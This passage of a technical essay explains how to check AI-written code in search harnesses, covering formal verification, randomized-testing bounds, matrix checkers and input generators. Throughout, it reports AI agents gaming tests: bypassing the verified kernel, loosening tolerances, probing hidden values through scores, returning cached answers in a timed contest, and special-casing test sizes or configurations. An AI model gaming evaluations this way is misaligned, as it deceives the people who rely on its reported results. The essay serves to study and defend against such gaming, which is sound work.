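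The agents also tried to get around the gate. Early on, they submitted wrappers that called the PyTorch reference, connecting code that bypassed the verified kernel, and test scripts with loosened tolerances. Kuiper's language contains commands such as "admit", which tell the verifier to accept a step without proof. Martínez and Sorensen therefore scan every kernel for these commands, and a person reviews each one. A few proofs about the framework are still missing. The guarantee also depends on the verifier, the translation into CUDA and the GPU compiler, any of which could have bugs.

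Proving properties of the compiled program can remove the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. The approach works for any source language and for hand-optimised machine code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the idea to existing software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. It converted these tests into specifications and proved that the code would not crash on any input up to a size limit. According to OpenNET's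 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor. Within those bounds it is far stronger than any number of random tests, but it rules out only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output. Claude proved something closer to full correctness for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by checking it against the published standard for the format.

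Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce, because a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the system. In mathematics, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The checker could not detect the mismatch because it does not compare the file with the paper.

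If each candidate in a search supplies its own specification, the search can raise its reward by weakening the specification until the proof is easy. The specification therefore belongs in the harness, where a person can review it once and no candidate can edit it.

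## What passing a randomized test proves

Few harnesses can require a proof of correctness, so most test each candidate on random inputs. A pass shows that the candidate was right on those inputs, but gives only probabilistic evidence about the rest. Running the same test on thousands of candidates makes it more likely that at least one incorrect candidate will pass.

### The chance of missing a bug

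Suppose a candidate gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the inputs that the harness might draw. A single draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is

P(pass) = (1 − p)^n.

A sorting function that fails on one list in a thousand has a 99.5% chance of passing a test on five randomly drawn lists and about a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000.

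| Share of inputs the code gets wrong | Passes 5 draws | Passes 100 draws | Passes 3,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n passes and no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a candidate passes on all 3,000 draws, p is below about 1/1,000 with 95% confidence, meaning that a candidate with a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The share of passing candidates that are this good need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the candidates tested were bad.

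KernelBench, the set of GPU tasks discussed earlier, tests each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). Passing all five shows, with 95% confidence, only that the kernel is wrong on no more than 45% of such inputs.

The test is stronger than that suggests, because each input is a large array. If the operation treats every number separately, an array of a million numbers amounts to a million small tests, and a fault that affects one number in 100,000 will almost certainly show up. But many numbers per array do not help when the fault depends on something all the draws share, such as the array's size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* points out that a kernel that mishandles the leftover elements at the end of an array can pass at the chosen size and fail at others. For such a kernel,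 p is zero under the harness's distribution, so more draws would not find the fault. The bound covers only the distribution that the harness draws from, and *RESOLVE* (2026) warns that uniform random data can miss whole branches of a program.

### Five hundred candidates

If each bad candidate has a 1% chance of surviving the tests and a search tries 500 of them, five will survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

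More draws can fix this at a modest price. To keep the chance that any of k bad candidates gets through below δ, it is enough to keep each one's chance below δ/k, which takes about

n = ln(k/δ) / p

draws. With p at 1/1,000 and δ at 5%, one candidate needs about 3,000 draws, 500 candidates need 9,200, and 100,000 candidates (the most that a run of Google's AlphaEvolve service allows) need 14,500. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) has the same logarithm in its guarantee for choosing the best of k model-written programs by their error on held-out data.

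Even so, a low chance of passing bad code does not make a passing candidate trustworthy if correct ones are rare. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let s be the probability that a candidate passes, and a the probability that it passes and is correct. If the search tries N independent candidates and returns one of the passing ones at random, the chance that it returns a correct program is

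(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success levels off at a/s. If one candidate in 100 is correct, and every correct candidate passes along with 1% of the wrong ones, success can't exceed about 50%, however long the search runs. If only one in 1,000 is correct, with the same pass rates, the limit falls to 9%. These limits are optimistic because they assume a random pick, whereas a search for speed favours programs that skip part of the work.

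*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern with unit tests written by people. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where false accepts were more likely. If a false accept is harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

A common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt a problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined groups in which at least one program passed the tests. In 12% to 14% of them, every passing program was wrong, so all the reinforcement went to wrong code. The leaky tests added 8.4 points to the training reward, but the difference on held-out tests was only 0.2 points, and the share of wrong programs did not detectably grow. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model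 was already making without teaching it to look for weaknesses in the tests.

For an ordinary search, a simple remedy is to test the winner again on new inputs. Because the winner was chosen before these inputs were drawn, the formula for a single candidate applies to them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a self-improving system for writing GPU kernels that repeats its robustness check with 16 random seeds on the exact bytes it is about to submit. Sixteen clean draws put p below about 17% at best, so a retest that relies on random draws alone should be much larger. If the winner fails and the harness moves on to the runner-up, selection begins again, though with far fewer candidates.

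### When to draw, and what to keep secret

All these formulas assume that the harness draws its inputs only after the candidate is submitted. Otherwise a table of stored answers, like the one in the sorting example, could pass any number of draws.

Generating random inputs late does not protect a test if the candidate can predict them. A computer normally produces random inputs from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same inputs. A candidate that contains the seed and a copy of the generator can work out the whole test in advance. A fixed seed, or one taken from the clock, is therefore no better than a published test. The harness can record the seed so that people can replay a failure, provided that it never grades with that seed again.

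Scores can leak hidden inputs too. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), agents try to speed up scientific and machine-learning code. In the recommended setup, an agent can request a score as often as it likes but submits only once, and the scoring tool reports only the speedup. One agent tried to work out two hidden values from the reported speedups: the size of the input and a number that determined how much of the loop could run in parallel. It sent the tool programs that slept for a time calculated from those values. This gained it nothing, because the final grade uses a second secret seed.

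A secret seed also fails to protect a test if there are too few inputs to choose from. If a harness picks one of eight array sizes, a candidate can include a special case for each size without knowing which will be picked. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) concludes that hidden checks stay valid only where the search cannot list the possibilities.

A wrong program can also pass a randomized test by exploiting a pattern in the input generator. In one task from Budanaz and colleagues, the program had to search an array for a match, and the agents could read a generator that always put the only match in the same region. Twelve final answers searched that region first, which was correct for every input this generator could produce but wrong whenever an earlier match existed. The judge rejected all twelve using a different generator, hidden from the agents, that put an earlier match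 in every input.

### Fresh inputs for the clock

As the sorting example showed, a candidate can return stored answers if the harness times it on inputs from an earlier run. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an AI agent named Twinkle describes doing this in July 2026, in a public contest to decompose batches of matrices into their eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The harness ran the program once to check its answers, then timed a second run on matrices with the same contents. Twinkle's program identified each matrix from its shape and 256 sampled entries, then returned the saved answer. It averaged 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 29.9 for Twinkle's best honest version, and briefly took first place.

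Every answer was correct, so more correctness tests on the same matrices would have made no difference. Twinkle proposes that no timed input may appear before its own timed call or be used again in a later one. Secret seeds don't replace this rule, because if the harness times the same secret matrix ten times, the first call fills the memory and the other nine read from it.

Budanaz and colleagues measured a speedup of 5,309 times on fixed inputs for a candidate that saved its results, and 20 times on new inputs. The test should also check the timed outputs after the clock stops, because a candidate could otherwise compute properly during the correctness test and return wrong results during the timing.

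A program's speed can also fail to carry over to untested configurations even when it has no saved answers. Gallego ran three frontier models in an evolutionary search for fast GPU kernels on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but the winning programs repeatedly checked which configuration they were running in, then used a highly tuned branch for the measured case and a slow or wrong one for the rest. Of 53 wins, 16 did not carry over to configurations held out from the search.

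### Rare triggers

A sort could work on every list except those whose first element is one particular 64-bit number. With uniform draws, p is 1 in 2^64, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A harness testing a billion lists a second would need about 1,750 years to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. The program therefore passes any practical randomized test, which is consistent with the rule of three because p really is tiny. But a tiny p doesn't make the program safe if someone can choose the inputs.

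A search doesn't favour such a program if the trigger never fires during scoring, because the trigger then can't raise the reward. A trigger that does raise the reward, such as one that returns a stored answer for a timed input, has to fire during scoring, and fresh inputs remove its benefit. The remaining cases are accidents, such as a counter that overflows on arrays with more than about two billion elements, and faults that a model plants for some purpose other than raising the score.

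Accidents of this kind can be expensive. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, looked up part of each division in a table of 2,048 entries, five of which the chip's designers had left out by mistake. The missing entries did not affect most divisions. The mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed the fault a year later while studying the reciprocals of prime numbers, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Random testing could find this fault, at least once people knew it existed. According to *Undocumented Corner*, a column in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, Andreas Kaiser used a program to compute about 25 billion random reciprocals and posted the failures. The run took about a day. At a millisecond per test, which a GPU kernel might need, 25 billion tests would take more than nine months.

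Some faults never show in the output. *LARK* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to verify GPU kernels, and it rejected a softmax kernel from llm.c, an open-source program for training language models. The kernel had a data race over a value it then discarded, so no comparison of outputs could reveal the problem. A proof would also catch a fault that is rarely triggered. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves two kernels equivalent, and for a defined class of kernels it can always determine whether they are.

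### Checking a matrix product without recomputing it

Another way to deal with untested inputs is to check every answer the program gives, even in use. Comparing each answer with the reference would do this, but it would mean running the slow reference code every time. Some tasks allow a much faster check.

The classic example of a randomized test is Rūsiņš Freivalds' 1977 method for checking matrix multiplication. A program receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The checker sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 at random, then computes A(Br) and compares it with Cr. If C = AB, the two always agree.

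Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 in place of 50:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The check misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that. *Fingerprints, Polynomials, and Pattern Matching* (Sinclair, 2003) gives a short proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The check can pass only if row i of D times r is zero. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one of the two equally likely values of entry j makes that product zero. So each round misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with fresh random vectors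 all miss it with probability below one in a million.

Unlike (1 − p)^n, this bound holds for every pair of matrices and every wrong answer, because the randomness is in the checker's choice of r. If a program is wrong only on a rare trigger, the same bound applies when the trigger occurs, because the check runs on that answer. But the checker must keep r secret until the program has returned C. If the program could read in advance that r was (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass, as long as the first column was correct.

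Ordinary multiplication of two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and one round of the check takes about 6n², so at n = 4,096 a round needs about 1,400 times fewer operations. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed the check on real processors and found that its running time, relative to the multiplication's, falls in proportion to 1/n. The saving in time is smaller than the operation count suggests, especially in the 16-bit format used for training large models, because GPUs have special hardware for big matrix products, and the check's narrow products use it less efficiently. The check also has to allow for rounding, so it can miss errors smaller than the tolerance.

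### Polynomials have no rare triggers

The Schwartz-Zippel bound extends the idea from matrices to polynomials, which are formulas built from additions and multiplications. Let Q be the difference between two polynomials, and let d be its degree. If the two are not identical and the checker picks each variable at random from a set S, then

P(Q = 0) ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in the set. With one variable, this is the familiar fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The general proof adds the variables one at a time.

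Suppose a candidate computes x² + y² instead of (x + y)². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2. If the test picks x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the bound on its chance of missing the error is 2%. The actual chance is 1.99%, since the two formulas agree only when x or y is zero.

If S is large, two different polynomials of low degree therefore disagree almost everywhere, so a few random inputs are nearly as good as a proof. This holds only if the candidate is such a polynomial. A line that adds 1 when x equals 17 breaks the assumption, and random inputs will again rarely trigger the error. *Mirage* (2024), a system that searches for faster versions of neural-network computations, can rely on a bound of this kind because it evaluates programs made from a defined set of operations. It tests them in arithmetic modulo prime numbers, which has no rounding. Equivalent programs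 always pass, and repeating the test makes the chance of accepting a non-equivalent pair as small as the user likes.

Random testing can still be slower than a formal proof. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) adapts this kind of search to Huawei's Ascend processors and supports both methods. It defaults to formal verification because the random tests ran on the CPU and were too slow, even though the formal verifier needs a new mathematical rule for each new operation.

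### Program checkers and self-testing

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned such tricks into a general theory of program checking in the late 1980s. As UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines it, a checker for a task receives an input and may run the program being checked. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must always accept. If the program is wrong on this input, the checker must reject with very high probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may do either.

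Sorting has a good checker. It makes one pass over the output to check that the numbers are in ascending order. To check that they are the same numbers as in the input, it picks a random x, multiplies together (x − number) for every number in each list, and compares the two products. With 1,000 numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime near a billion, larger than any number in the lists, the chance of missing a difference is at most about one in a million by the Schwartz-Zippel bound.

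Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further by using a program to help test and correct itself. Suppose a program P should compute 7x modulo 101. The tester picks random x and y and checks that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), with all arithmetic modulo 101. A program that nearly always passes must multiply by the same constant on most inputs. The tester then checks that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 7 for random x to confirm that the constant is 7.

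The corrector then handles the inputs that remain wrong. If P fails only at x = 40, the corrector picks a random r and returns P(40 + r) − P(r) instead of using P(40) directly. With r = 13, this gives 68 − 91, which is 78 modulo 101, the right answer. Only two of the 101 possible values of r, 0 and 40, require calling P on the bad input, so taking the most common answer over several tries makes an error very unlikely. A rare trigger does little harm here because the corrector calls P only on randomized inputs. But it needs at least two calls instead of one, which isn't worthwhile if the candidate was chosen for being slightly faster.

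It is safer to assume that self-testing/correcting pairs exist only for certain classes of functions, as MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* says, because the method needs an equation that links the answer on one input to the answers on random others. Linear functions, matrix products and polynomials have such an equation, but a parser or a scheduling rule usually doesn't. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, makes the broader claim that these pairs exist for any function.

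Other tasks also have simple checkers. A harness can check a solution to a system of equations by substituting it back, or a factorization by multiplying the factors. In the transaction-scheduling task, the harness could easily have checked that a schedule was complete, but checking that no shorter schedule exists would be much harder. For a typical neural-network layer that mixes several operations, the best available check may be to compare the output with the reference implementation's on many new random inputs.

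A checker that takes little compute can stay in place after the search ends. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to catch arithmetic errors while the system runs.

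## Choosing the random inputs

The chance p that a random input exposes a fault depends on the distribution the harness draws from as well as on the code.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing test inputs on 838 AI-written GPU kernels that had already passed earlier tests. Five random inputs from each task's usual distribution flagged 177 kernels, and 32 such inputs flagged 179. Spreading the 32 inputs over eight distributions raised the count to 289, and 32 boundary inputs, such as zeros and extremely large numbers, flagged 309.

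Not every flagged kernel is broken. One gave the right output but overwrote the negative numbers in its input, which the reference leaves unchanged. Another added a tiny constant before a division, so it could return a finite number where the reference returned infinity, and some engineers would prefer that. Even so, the 27 extra draws from the usual distribution raised the number of flagged kernels by a net two, while changing the distribution raised it by more than a hundred.

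*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) shows how the usual inputs can hide a serious bug. One kernel had to add up a column of numbers and apply GELU, a function that returns almost zero for inputs below about −3. A loop in the kernel stopped one step early, so it added only half the column. With the benchmark's usual inputs, that half already summed to between −10 and −4, so GELU turned both the right sum and the wrong one into almost zero. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, well within the test's tolerance of 0.01. Sufficiently positive inputs would have exposed the bug.

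The team found this case with a tool that uses a solver to check whether any input would make a given output differ from the reference. Among 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed the random tests, the tool found 600 with bugs. Of these, 226 computed the wrong function. The other 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races, and better inputs might not have revealed those bugs.

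### When every test number is positive

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the test's exact size, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it unchanged. The reported speedup was 374 times, the highest Zhang and colleagues saw on the benchmark.

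For any other size, the kernel actually computed ReLU, so a test that varied only the sizes would always have passed it. Catching the shortcut requires an input of the original size that contains negative numbers.

Zhang and colleagues built such a test for KernelBench-Verified. Seven frontier models wrote five kernels for each of the 250 problems, and each kernel had to match PyTorch on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by -1. The larger numbers are meant to expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors, the smaller ones are meant to expose division by values near zero, and the negated ones are meant to expose shortcuts that depend on the sign. The input sizes stay fixed because a kernel can legitimately specialize to a known size.

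The hidden inputs alone affected 29 problems, or 11.6%. On each, at least one model had a kernel that passed the standard test and failed one of the new versions. Twenty-six of the 29 were among the 100 single-operation tasks, where a shortcut is easiest to write. The hidden inputs and a separate correction to the speed of the PyTorch baseline both affected another six problems. Of the new versions, negation caught the most failures.

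Some of the failures look like ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This needs only one pass over the data, but it loses precision when the two quantities are nearly equal. The kernel passed on the original numbers but was off by up to 0.236 on the tripled ones and 0.089 on the small ones.

An incorrect kernel can still pass all four fixed versions. If the original numbers all lie between 0 and 1, every version contains numbers of only one sign, so a ReLU kernel could check just the first number and return the input if it was positive or zeros if it was negative. Inputs that mix signs would make this kernel fail. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the original benchmark, includes a function that draws from a pool of distributions, some with both signs, some strictly positive and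 some with occasional very large values. The benchmark's tasks don't use this function by default.

### An average that hides the error

The kernel mentioned earlier that read its labels by row instead of by column passed the hidden inputs. Its task was to compute a hinge loss, which scores predictions against labels of +1 or −1. The task supplies a table of predictions, 32,768 by 32,768, with one label for each column. For every entry, the program should compute

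max(0, 1 − prediction × label)

and then average the results. Kimi K2.6's kernel used the label for the entry's row.

The mistake is obvious on a small table with predictions of 0.2 and 0.9 in the first row and 0.4 and 0.7 in the second, where the first column's label is +1 and the second's is −1. The correct entries are 0.8, 1.9, 0.6 and 1.7, which average 1.25. The kernel gets 0.8, 0.1, 1.4 and 1.7, which average 1.00.

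The full table has about a billion entries, and the random labels are independent of the random predictions. Each label is therefore compared with a similar mix of predictions whether the kernel reads it by row or by column, and the two averages typically differ by about 0.00001, well below the tolerance of 0.001. Tripling or negating the numbers leaves the predictions and labels unrelated, so none of the four versions could reveal the error. A table in which every prediction equals its column's label would reveal it, because the true loss is 0 and the kernel would return about 1.

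### A product that stops early

A second surviving kernel, by GPT-5.5, computed running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. It filled the output with zeros, multiplied along each row, and stopped once the product was exactly zero. The product of random numbers between 0 and 1 shrinks quickly, and 32-bit floating point rounds anything much smaller than 10^−45 to zero. The product therefore reaches zero after roughly 100 numbers, and the kernel skips the rest of the row. It ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

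Zhang and colleagues report that the code passed all four versions, but they can have tested it on only three. They dropped the tripled version of this problem because the reference produced infinities or other invalid results. Tripling the numbers makes the product grow by about 10% a step on average, so it overflows after about 900 steps instead of shrinking to zero.

They class the kernel as a genuine hack, which seems right about the speed but not the output. Once a product is zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so the kernel is correct on every finite input, apart from rounding effects. (The output would differ if an infinity or a NaN, the "not a number" value produced by operations such as 0/0, came later in the row.) A correctness test would therefore find almost no errors. On numbers close to 1, the product would not reach zero, so the kernel would have to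 work through the whole row and would probably lose its speed advantage. The input distribution therefore matters for the timing, but the team timed every kernel only on the original inputs.

Both kernels came from an audit of the 453 kernels that passed the hidden inputs and still beat PyTorch. Two language models read each kernel, and both flagged the same six. The team reviewed those six, judged four to be hacks (0.9% of the 453), and accepted the two with loops fixed at 64 and 128. The remaining two hacks replaced a normalization step with a constant and a random starting state with zeros, which changed the tested outputs too little to exceed the tolerance.

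More than four kernels are probably wrong. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged another eight by itself, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebra that happens to stay within the tolerance on the hidden inputs. By that description, these are also false accepts, whether or not they count as hacks.

For the four hacks, the team removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the shortcuts reappeared. This suggests that the models had tailored their code to the inputs they could see, although an ordinary indexing mistake could also disappear on a second attempt.

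### Boundary values

Software testers have long known that mistakes cluster at the edges of what a program accepts, such as an empty list, a list of one item or the largest permitted number. GPU kernels have such edges in both the sizes of their arrays and the values those arrays hold.

Softmax, for example, turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1 by computing e^x for each number and dividing each result by their total. A kernel often reads a row into a block whose width is a power of two, so a row of three numbers in a block of four leaves one spare slot. The kernel should fill that slot with −∞, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the total. If it fills the slot with 0 instead, it adds e^0, or 1, to the total. For a row of three zeros, it then returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the bug causes no error.

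In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Dipankar Sarkar planted this bug and eight others, all based on mistakes documented in model-written code, and added 15 correct kernels as controls. The test harness drew array sizes from lists that mixed regular values such as 256 with awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025. It caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 controls. The kernel with the softmax bug failed 13 of 30 tests with the mixed sizes, 6 of 10 with only boundary sizes, and 0 of 10 with only regular sizes.

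Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the results show which kinds of mistake each test can catch and say nothing about how often models make them. In a companion study, Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs, with ten planted bugs and 16 controls. Each kernel faced eight tests under each method. Five of the methods show the pattern:

| Inputs | Failed tests, buggy kernels | Failed tests, correct kernels |
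|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (such as 128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes (such as 1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, with 5% of numbers replaced by zeros, infinities or NaN | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, with many extreme or invalid numbers | 99% | 94% |

The last two methods are unusable as a gate in this form. The harness counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference returned the same NaN, so it rejected correct kernels. It must have rejected some of the buggy kernels for the same reason. Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes for the gate and, until the harness is changed, extreme values only for closer inspection.

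Li and colleagues later ran the KernelMutate strategies on the same set. Every strategy, even five plain random draws, caught all ten planted bugs, so the bugs are too easy to catch to help rank good strategies. Testing with boundary values, meaning extreme numbers rather than awkward sizes, also wrongly flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels.

Boundary sizes can hide bugs as well as reveal them. One planted bug in an attention kernel left out a division by the square root of an array dimension, which has little effect on the output when that dimension is small. Boundary sizes exposed the bug in 25% of tests and mixed sizes in 50%. At 25% per test, eight draws would miss it only about 10% of the time. More draws would not help with the softmax bug at regular sizes, because its detection rate there is zero.

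This is a good reason to draw from a mixture. Suppose a fifth of the draws use boundary sizes and 60% of those expose the softmax bug. Then p is 12% overall, and 25 draws miss the bug about 4% of the time. An equal mixture of k distributions needs at most about k times as many draws as the best of them alone, and the tester doesn't have to know in advance which is best. Awkward sizes belong in the mixture only if the task includes them, since otherwise the harness will reject kernels specialized to the one size that matters.

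Some boundaries lie in the middle of the range. By default, the hardshrink operation sets every number from −0.5 to 0.5 to zero, including the two endpoints. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports a library kernel that left the endpoints unchanged. Random draws rarely land on exactly 0.5, but a tester who reads the definition would try it first.

Better inputs still miss some bugs. Vu and Tan used symbolic algebra to check 2,408 kernels from production libraries and found 82 real bugs. They estimate that comparing outputs could have detected only 47 of these, even in theory. Some of the others depend on leftover data in memory, write outside the output array, or cause errors smaller than the tolerance.

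### Four kinds of input generator

For programs other than kernels, someone has to design the input distributions for each new task. Language models can write the tests, but their tests cover important boundary values poorly. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how well model-written tests covered different kinds of boundary value. The tests scored about 93% for true-or-false inputs, which are obvious from the source code, but 39% for empty values, 35% for null values and 24% for negative numbers.

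Testing code on specific examples and also checking general rules on many generated inputs can catch more bugs than either method alone. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka and Tanaka (2025) had a model write both kinds of test. Each kind found 68.75% of the bugs, and the two together found 81.25%.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) goes further by asking the model for programs that generate inputs. Its tests are for programming-contest problems, where a solution has to be fast as well as correct. In one example, the input is a tree, and the task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive solution walks from each node to the root. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes this takes only about a million steps. It takes about five billion if the tree is a single long chain, which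 a random generator would practically never produce.

The system combines four kinds of generator:

1. The model directly writes ten small inputs that imitate the examples in the problem statement.
2. The model writes a program that draws random inputs within the permitted ranges, and the system runs it 20 times.
3. If the answer falls into categories such as yes and no, the model instead writes one random generator per category, and the system runs each ten times. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always said "no" would pass.
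4. The model describes several plausible but flawed solutions, works out what would break them, and writes a generator for each weakness, such as the long chain. The system runs each of these ten times too.

A separate model-written program discards invalid inputs. Up to eight solutions by human programmers supply the expected outputs, and the system keeps a test only when the solutions agree.

He and colleagues measured precision, the share of passing programs that are really correct, using verdicts from the contest sites' own tests:

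| Generators in use | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inputs only | 42% | 81% | 63% |
| Direct inputs and random generators | 65% | 91% | 77% |
| All, including inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79% | 93% | 79% |

The share of correct programs that passed fell by less than two points in each column, so the extra inputs caught wrong programs without rejecting many correct ones. The aimed inputs helped most with the small Qwen model. According to He et al., the gains were larger on weaker programmers' code because it more often gets the right answer by a slow method.

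On the hardest problems, where few of the Qwen model's programs were correct, precision was still only 56%.

The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with these tests and once with tests from TACO, an older dataset. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of 105 separate problems on the first attempt. It solved 37.0% after training with the TACO tests and 39.4% after training with the new ones, a difference of only two or three problems. The gap was wider when the model had ten attempts. It then solved 57.1% after training with the TACO tests and 64.8% after training with the new ones.

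### Inputs aimed at one program

The fourth generator targets mistakes that some program might make. A harness can also analyze the candidate's code to look for an input that breaks that particular program. Contestants on some programming sites do this when they "hack" one another's solutions, and *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates it with a language-model agent.

The agent first tests the harness's own tools. It looks for illegal inputs that the input validator accepts and legal ones it rejects, and for wrong answers that the output checker accepts and right ones it rejects. After repairing these tools, it reads the candidate, runs it on small inputs to test for suspected weaknesses, and writes a generator for a full-sized attack. An attack counts only if the input is legal, a trusted solution handles it, and the candidate fails.

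Reading the code lets the agent find rare triggers that random inputs would practically never hit. Some programs compare long strings by computing a short number, a hash, from each. If the hash formula uses fixed constants, the agent can calculate two different strings with the same hash, and the program will treat them as equal. Only about 0.4% of the submissions were vulnerable to this attack, and it worked on all of those.

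The agent attacked wrong programs that had passed an existing set of tests. It broke 65% of them with DeepSeek V3.2, and 24% when the model's reasoning was switched off. Adding the successful inputs to that set of tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 86% to 96% on problems with ordinary output checking, and from 84% to 96% on problems that need a custom checker. The share of correct programs accepted stayed at about 96%. On the same 2,000 problems, the HardTestGen tests rejected 79% of the wrong programs for the first type of problem and 75% for the second.

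The comparison overstates CodeHacker's performance if the wrong programs in the final score include those that the agent had attacked, as the set-up suggests. An input built to break one program will break it again, but may be less effective against a new one. A search can avoid this problem by attacking its own winning program instead of relying on old attacks.

A failed attack is only moderate evidence that the winner is correct, because the best agent missed 35% of the wrong programs. If half of the winners that reach this stage are wrong, and the agent never breaks a correct one, surviving the attack lowers the chance that a winner is wrong from 50% to about 26%.

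## Deciding whether an output is correct

The oracle decides whether a candidate's output on a test input is correct. There are five main kinds, and each misses different errors.

### Five kinds of oracle

The simplest oracle is a stored answer. A harness for sorting might store the list 3, 1, 2 with the expected output 1, 2, 3. Stored answers can't detect mistakes on inputs that aren't stored. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), coding agents wrote new tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Their tests exposed 589 wrong programs, across 74 of the problems, that the official tests had accepted.

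A reference implementation can compute the answer for any new input, so it works with random tests. But the harness then treats the reference's errors as correct. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from Liger, a library of kernels for training language models. A correct Liger kernel returned 0.00146484, where the exact answer is about 0.00146491. PyTorch's 16-bit version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so a comparison with PyTorch flagged the kernel as wrong. A reference that uses 64-bit arithmetic, like the one in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, avoids most of this problem.

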